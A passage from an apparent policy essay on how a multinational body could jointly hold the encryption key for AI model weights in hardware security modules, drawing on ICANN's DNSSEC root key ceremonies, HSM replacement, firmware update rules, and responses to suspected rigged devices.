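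The encryption method also matters because the custody body may store its files for decades. A large quantum computer could calculate the private key from an elliptic-curve public key, and anyone who had kept a copy of the files could then decrypt them. THQC, one of the seven previews, splits the decryption key of HQC, a method that NIST selected in 2025 because it should withstand quantum computers. Until such schemes have gone through public review, the members could encrypt the weight key with two different methods, so an attacker would have to break both.

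NIST's role in Dual_EC is a reason for caution, but this time the designers' names, previews and talks are public.

### What dividing the key cannot prevent

One honest device protects the key only if its algorithm is sound. If nine makers in nine countries all used Dual_EC with the NSA's Q, anyone who had the secret number and saw some earlier output from each device could calculate all nine contributions, even if every maker were honest. Myst's chips all run the same program, and Mavroudis and colleagues acknowledge that an error in it, or in the constants of the curve, would remove the protection. The members should therefore use at least two programs written by separate teams, and random-number generators of different designs.

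Commitments also cannot force a device to reveal its number. In a public draw, the last member to reveal can calculate the result before anyone else and, if it dislikes the result, claim that its device has failed. In the earlier example with 2 rigged HSMs among 20, the maker had a 55% chance of escaping detection when the members opened 5. If it can force one new draw, its chance rises to 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.55, or about 80%. The members can prevent this by having each HSM divide its number among the others before the draw, so that the others can reconstruct it if that HSM stops responding. This requires enough honest devices to reach the quorum, so under a 6-of-9 rule, it works as long as no more than three devices fail to respond.

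A device can also leak information by choosing when to fail. Dauterman and colleagues calculate that it can leak about log₂(T + 1) bits this way over T requests, or about 10 bits over 1,000 requests. They advise users to discard a security key the first time it fails to complete a login. An HSM costs much more and holds a key share, but the members should at least take it out of service and investigate after its first failure.

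The computer that encrypts the weights and the computer that decrypts them both have access to the weight key, no matter how carefully the HSMs divide the private key. The developer that trained the model also had the unencrypted weights before then.

In principle, the HSMs could use the symmetric schemes among the NIST previews to decrypt the files jointly, so that no machine ever held the weight key. This would be slow, because the usual cipher works on 16-byte blocks and a terabyte contains about 62 billion of them. It would also achieve little, because the AI chips would still need the decrypted weights.

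## Running the devices and responding to suspected subversion

Once the members have generated their key, they have to run the devices for years, and at some point they will need to update or replace a device, or decide whether they can still trust it. The closest existing model is the key that protects the internet's domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has altered an entry in this directory, and they all depend on a single key, the root key. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, looks after the root key for internet users everywhere. Its affiliate PTI does the daily work under the older name IANA.

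### Who can use the root key

ICANN keeps the root key in HSMs at two guarded sites, in El Segundo, California, and on the American East Coast. Staff usually use it four times a year, in what are called ceremonies, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. At each one, they sign the working keys that the American company Verisign uses to sign the top level of the directory for the next three months.

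IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "Crypto Officers" to take part before an HSM will use the key. Each site has its own seven, who are volunteers from various countries and may not be affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign. Their smart cards stay in a safe at the site, and the officers hold the keys to it, as one officer explains in LACNIC's *An Singular Anecdote about the DNS Root Zone Signing Ceremony*. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA has published, so the protection comes from the locked boxes and the people in the room.

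Staff store the HSMs and backups in signed, sealed and numbered bags whenever no trusted person is watching them. If they lose track of a backup while carrying a new key between the sites, they treat the key as compromised and never use it. A custody body should adopt this rule so that its members don't have to argue about whether anything happened to the backup.

The quorum itself is a weaker model, because each HSM contains the whole root key and only the HSM's own software counts the cards. During the Covid pandemic, the officers could attend only remotely, so staff at the site must have handled the cards for them. ICANN also reduced the number of ceremonies by signing nine months of working keys at once in April 2020 and again in February 2021. A custody body could not build up a similar reserve, because any weights it decrypted in advance would be unprotected.

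### What a public ceremony proves

Anyone can watch a ceremony online, and a few observers can attend in person after reading the draft script, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 54*. For the ceremony of 11 February 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* provides the annotated script, recordings from three cameras, the signing computer's operating system with a hash to check it, and logs from the computer and the HSM. It also provides the script and recordings of an acceptance test for a new backup HSM. Outside auditors check the operation every year, and IANA (2026) reported their sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions.

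These records are good evidence that staff followed the script, that enough officers took part, and that the HSM signed what it was supposed to sign. They cannot show what else happened inside the HSM. If the maker had rigged the HSM's random-number generator, the ceremony that created the root key would have looked the same on all three cameras. IANA publishes the source code of its signing software, but its *Root Zone KSK Operator Software Maintenance Procedure* (2025) explains that this software controls the HSM through a library from the maker.

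The current signatures leave no room for a covert channel because they are a type of RSA signature with no random part, so each message has only one valid signature. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reports that ICANN plans to generate an ECDSA root key in 2027 and phase out RSA in 2029. With ECDSA, a subverted HSM could leak the root key through the random part of its signatures, which everyone can download, unless a second machine checked that part, as in True2F.

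### When the maker stopped producing the HSM

In April 2023, ICANN learned that the maker of its HSM, the Keyper, would discontinue it without a replacement. A Keyper cannot transfer its keys to another maker's device, according to ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024), so ICANN needed a new root key as well as new HSMs. It abandoned a successor key that it had generated on the old devices in April 2023.

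ICANN shortlisted HSMs from Thales and Utimaco and chose the Thales Luna, mainly for its built-in display and separate backup device. ICANN's published criteria included a maker with a solid reputation, but not the maker's country or owners, or access to the source code. ICANN planned to create the key on the Luna while the device's certificate was still pending. It considered this a low risk as long as the certificate arrived before the key went into use, citing "the vendor's reputation", but Crypto AG also had a good reputation for most of its history.

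The Keyper had met the highest level of the older FIPS standard, but ICANN accepted the second-highest level of the new one for the Luna. ICANN considers the main difference to be that a top-level device erases its keys when someone tampers with the casing, even if the device is switched off. It said it would respond to a break-in the same way with either device. That is reasonable for the root key, because a stolen root key becomes useless once it is replaced. A custody body cannot undo a theft of weights by replacing a key, so it has more reason to insist on the top level, although a member could then lose its key share if a battery failed.

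ICANN generated the new key in April 2024, published its public half in January 2025, and switched to it on 11 October 2026, three and a half years after the maker's notice. The change took this long mainly because computers across the internet first had to add the new key. ICANN said the switch had gone as planned but that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief found isolated failures, including mail servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system. A custody body could move much faster because it has only its own devices to change.

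Verisign had also used the Keyper for its working keys. *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (Wessels, 2025) announced that it would move to Thales too, with a plan to switch back if something failed. Both kinds of root key had therefore depended on one maker and now depend on another. A custody body that bought from makers in at least three states could lose one without having to replace everything at once.

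### Rules for updates

The members should buy devices that accept new firmware only if both the maker and the custody body have signed it, with the custody body's signature requiring the same quorum as the weight key. Otherwise, a smaller group of signers could approve an update that removes the quorum check. The maker has to build this requirement in before delivery, because if a later update added it, the members would have to trust that update on the maker's signature alone.

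Before the members sign, two states outside the maker's alliances should check that the firmware matches its source code and read every change since the last version. They should be most suspicious of changes to constants and self-test answers, because those were the only values Juniper's intruder altered in the random number generator. After a fix, they should also do more than repeat the test that exposed the fault. In 1979, Crypto AG supplied replacement chips for the HC-500 that stopped the attack Argentina's navy had found but left the messages readable to the NSA.

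Urgent fixes leave less time for this. In November 2026 an internal NSA network for classified information failed during maintenance, within days of failures at United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and Apple. The Los Angeles Times' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said this was not a cyberattack and blamed the number of organisations upgrading their systems at the same time. Republic World's *NSA Internal Network Goes Offline Amid Week Of US System Outages* reports that Senator Mark Warner said AI now finds flaws so quickly that organisations are under pressure to fix them immediately, often all at once. Investigators had not yet established the cause of each failure, but one faulty update could disable all of a custody body's devices of the same model.

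The members can limit this risk by updating a few devices at a time. Under Forethought's 6-of-9 rule, they can update three, the number that one state may safely supply, but should wait for the examiners to finish before updating a fourth. Updated devices should block older firmware, which an attacker could install to reintroduce a flaw that the maker had fixed.

The custody body can usually wait for the examination, because outsiders can seldom reach a flaw in an HSM that sits in a guarded room and has no open internet connection. The members can also stop approving requests for a few days, because AI chips that already have the weights in memory can run the model without the key. If the flaw is already leaking secrets, for example through predictable random numbers in signatures, they should switch off the affected devices, because an update would not make the leaked secrets secret again.

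### The first days after a suspicion

Suspicion might start with a device that fails during a request, two encrypted files that should match but do not, a researcher's discovery, or a tip from an intelligence service. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), suspicion that an incident has exposed the root key is enough to start replacing it. The operators can publish an interim key within 48 hours and must create a permanent one at a ceremony within 90 days. The plan's scenarios include a broken algorithm and failed or stolen equipment, but not a device rigged by its maker, so a custody body would have to write its own procedures for that case.

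The member that hosts the suspected device should not restart, update or open it, because doing so could erase both the evidence and the key share. The member should disconnect the data lines but keep the power on, save the logs and everything the device has sent, and let other members put their seals on it. It should not return the device to the maker, which has the most to lose from a bad result. The maker's engineers can answer questions, but the examiners should keep control of the device.

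A state outside the maker's alliances, and preferably outside the accuser's, should then examine it. The examiners can start with an unused device from the same batch, which they can cut open without destroying a key share. The custody body therefore has to keep sealed spares of every type it has used, including retired types. ICANN destroyed several of its old HSMs in 2026, which protects any keys still in them but leaves fewer devices for a later investigation.

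If the suspicion concerns the design, the members should suspend every device from that maker. The computer that decrypts the weights then ignores their contributions. Under a 6-of-9 rule, this has the following effect:

| Devices suspended | Devices left | Members needed to block a request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | None, because the key is unusable |

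With three devices suspended, the key still works, but only if all six remaining members agree. The members should therefore keep spare devices from other makers, already examined and under seal.

### New shares for the same key

A suspended device still contains a valid key share, but the members can make that share worthless without changing the key. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, A, B and C had the shares 17, 10 and 3 of the key 5, modulo 19. Suppose C's device is under suspicion. A's and B's HSMs each choose a random line whose height at x = 0 is 0, say x and 3x. The lines add up to 4x, and every share increases by the height of this line at its position:

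| Member | Old share | Added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| C (replacement device) | 3 | 12 | 15 |

The key is still 5, because the added line does not change the height at x = 0. Anyone who combines C's old share with A's new one gets 11 instead. A and B must also erase their old shares, because B's old 10 and C's old 3 would still give 5.

New shares are enough if the suspected device only ever held one share. If it created the whole key, decrypted the weights or stored a full backup, or if its maker supplied enough devices for a quorum, the members need a new key. They generate it on devices not under suspicion and approve one last use of the old key. A jointly supervised computer then decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them under the new key. After checking that the new files open, the members destroy the old files and the old key.

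### What a new key cannot protect

ICANN plans to revoke its old root key on 11 January 2027, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Computers that follow the update procedure will then reject the key's signatures, so anyone who stole it after that could do little with it.

The custody body cannot revoke the weight key in this way, because decryption does not depend on anyone else's computer. Copies already taken still open with the old key, so the new key protects only files encrypted with it, including later versions of the model.

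The investigators therefore need to find out who could have copied the old files. If nobody copied them, replacing the key and destroying the files removes the danger. But the host state controls the building and possibly the access logs, so the other members need their own records of who read the disks. The members should also use a separate joint key for each model, so that one leaked private key exposes only one model.

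Leaked weights lose much of their value once anyone can download an equally good model. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, most of them open-weight, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. These estimates suggest that a thief's exclusive advantage would last from a few months to about a year. If the members took more than three years to notice, as Juniper did, replacing the key would do almost nothing to limit the damage from the stolen model.

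Both estimates measure general ability and predate the leading models of late 2026, so they may not apply to a model with unusual skills, such as breaking into computers. The advantage would also last longer if governments stopped companies from openly releasing their best models. A thief could immediately use the model to attack others or help build its successor, and the results would outlast the model's lead.

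### False accusations and disagreements

A member that wants to stop the others from using the model has a reason to make a false accusation. It normally needs three allies to block a request, but if it gets three devices suspended, it can block every request alone. It might also hope to sell replacements from its own industry, which may have been a motive for China's claims about Nvidia's H20.

The best evidence is a test that other members can repeat, such as the one for ROCA. An intelligence service that learned of a backdoor by spying may not want to reveal how it knows, but it can still tell the examiners where to look. The accuser should have to name the device and the suspected fault, and the suspension should end after a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, unless the examiners ask for longer. If the examiners reach no conclusion, as the Swiss army's signals office did, the members can replace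 the devices without declaring anyone guilty, and the accuser's veto ends once the replacements are running.

ICANN can decide such matters quickly because only ICANN and PTI representatives sit on the committee in charge. A custody body of nine states needs different rules for suspending devices and for resuming their use. Two members should be enough to suspend a maker's devices for a short time, since a mistaken suspension does little harm when spares are ready. Replacing the key takes six members in any case, because they have to decrypt the weights one last time. Neither the accuser nor the maker's state should choose the examiners or vote on their report.

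Each member should have one vote on these questions, because under the vote weighting Forethought proposes, the United States could clear an American HSM maker by itself. A member that still distrusts a device after the vote can switch off its own HSM. If any four members do so, the key is unusable until they switch their HSMs back on.
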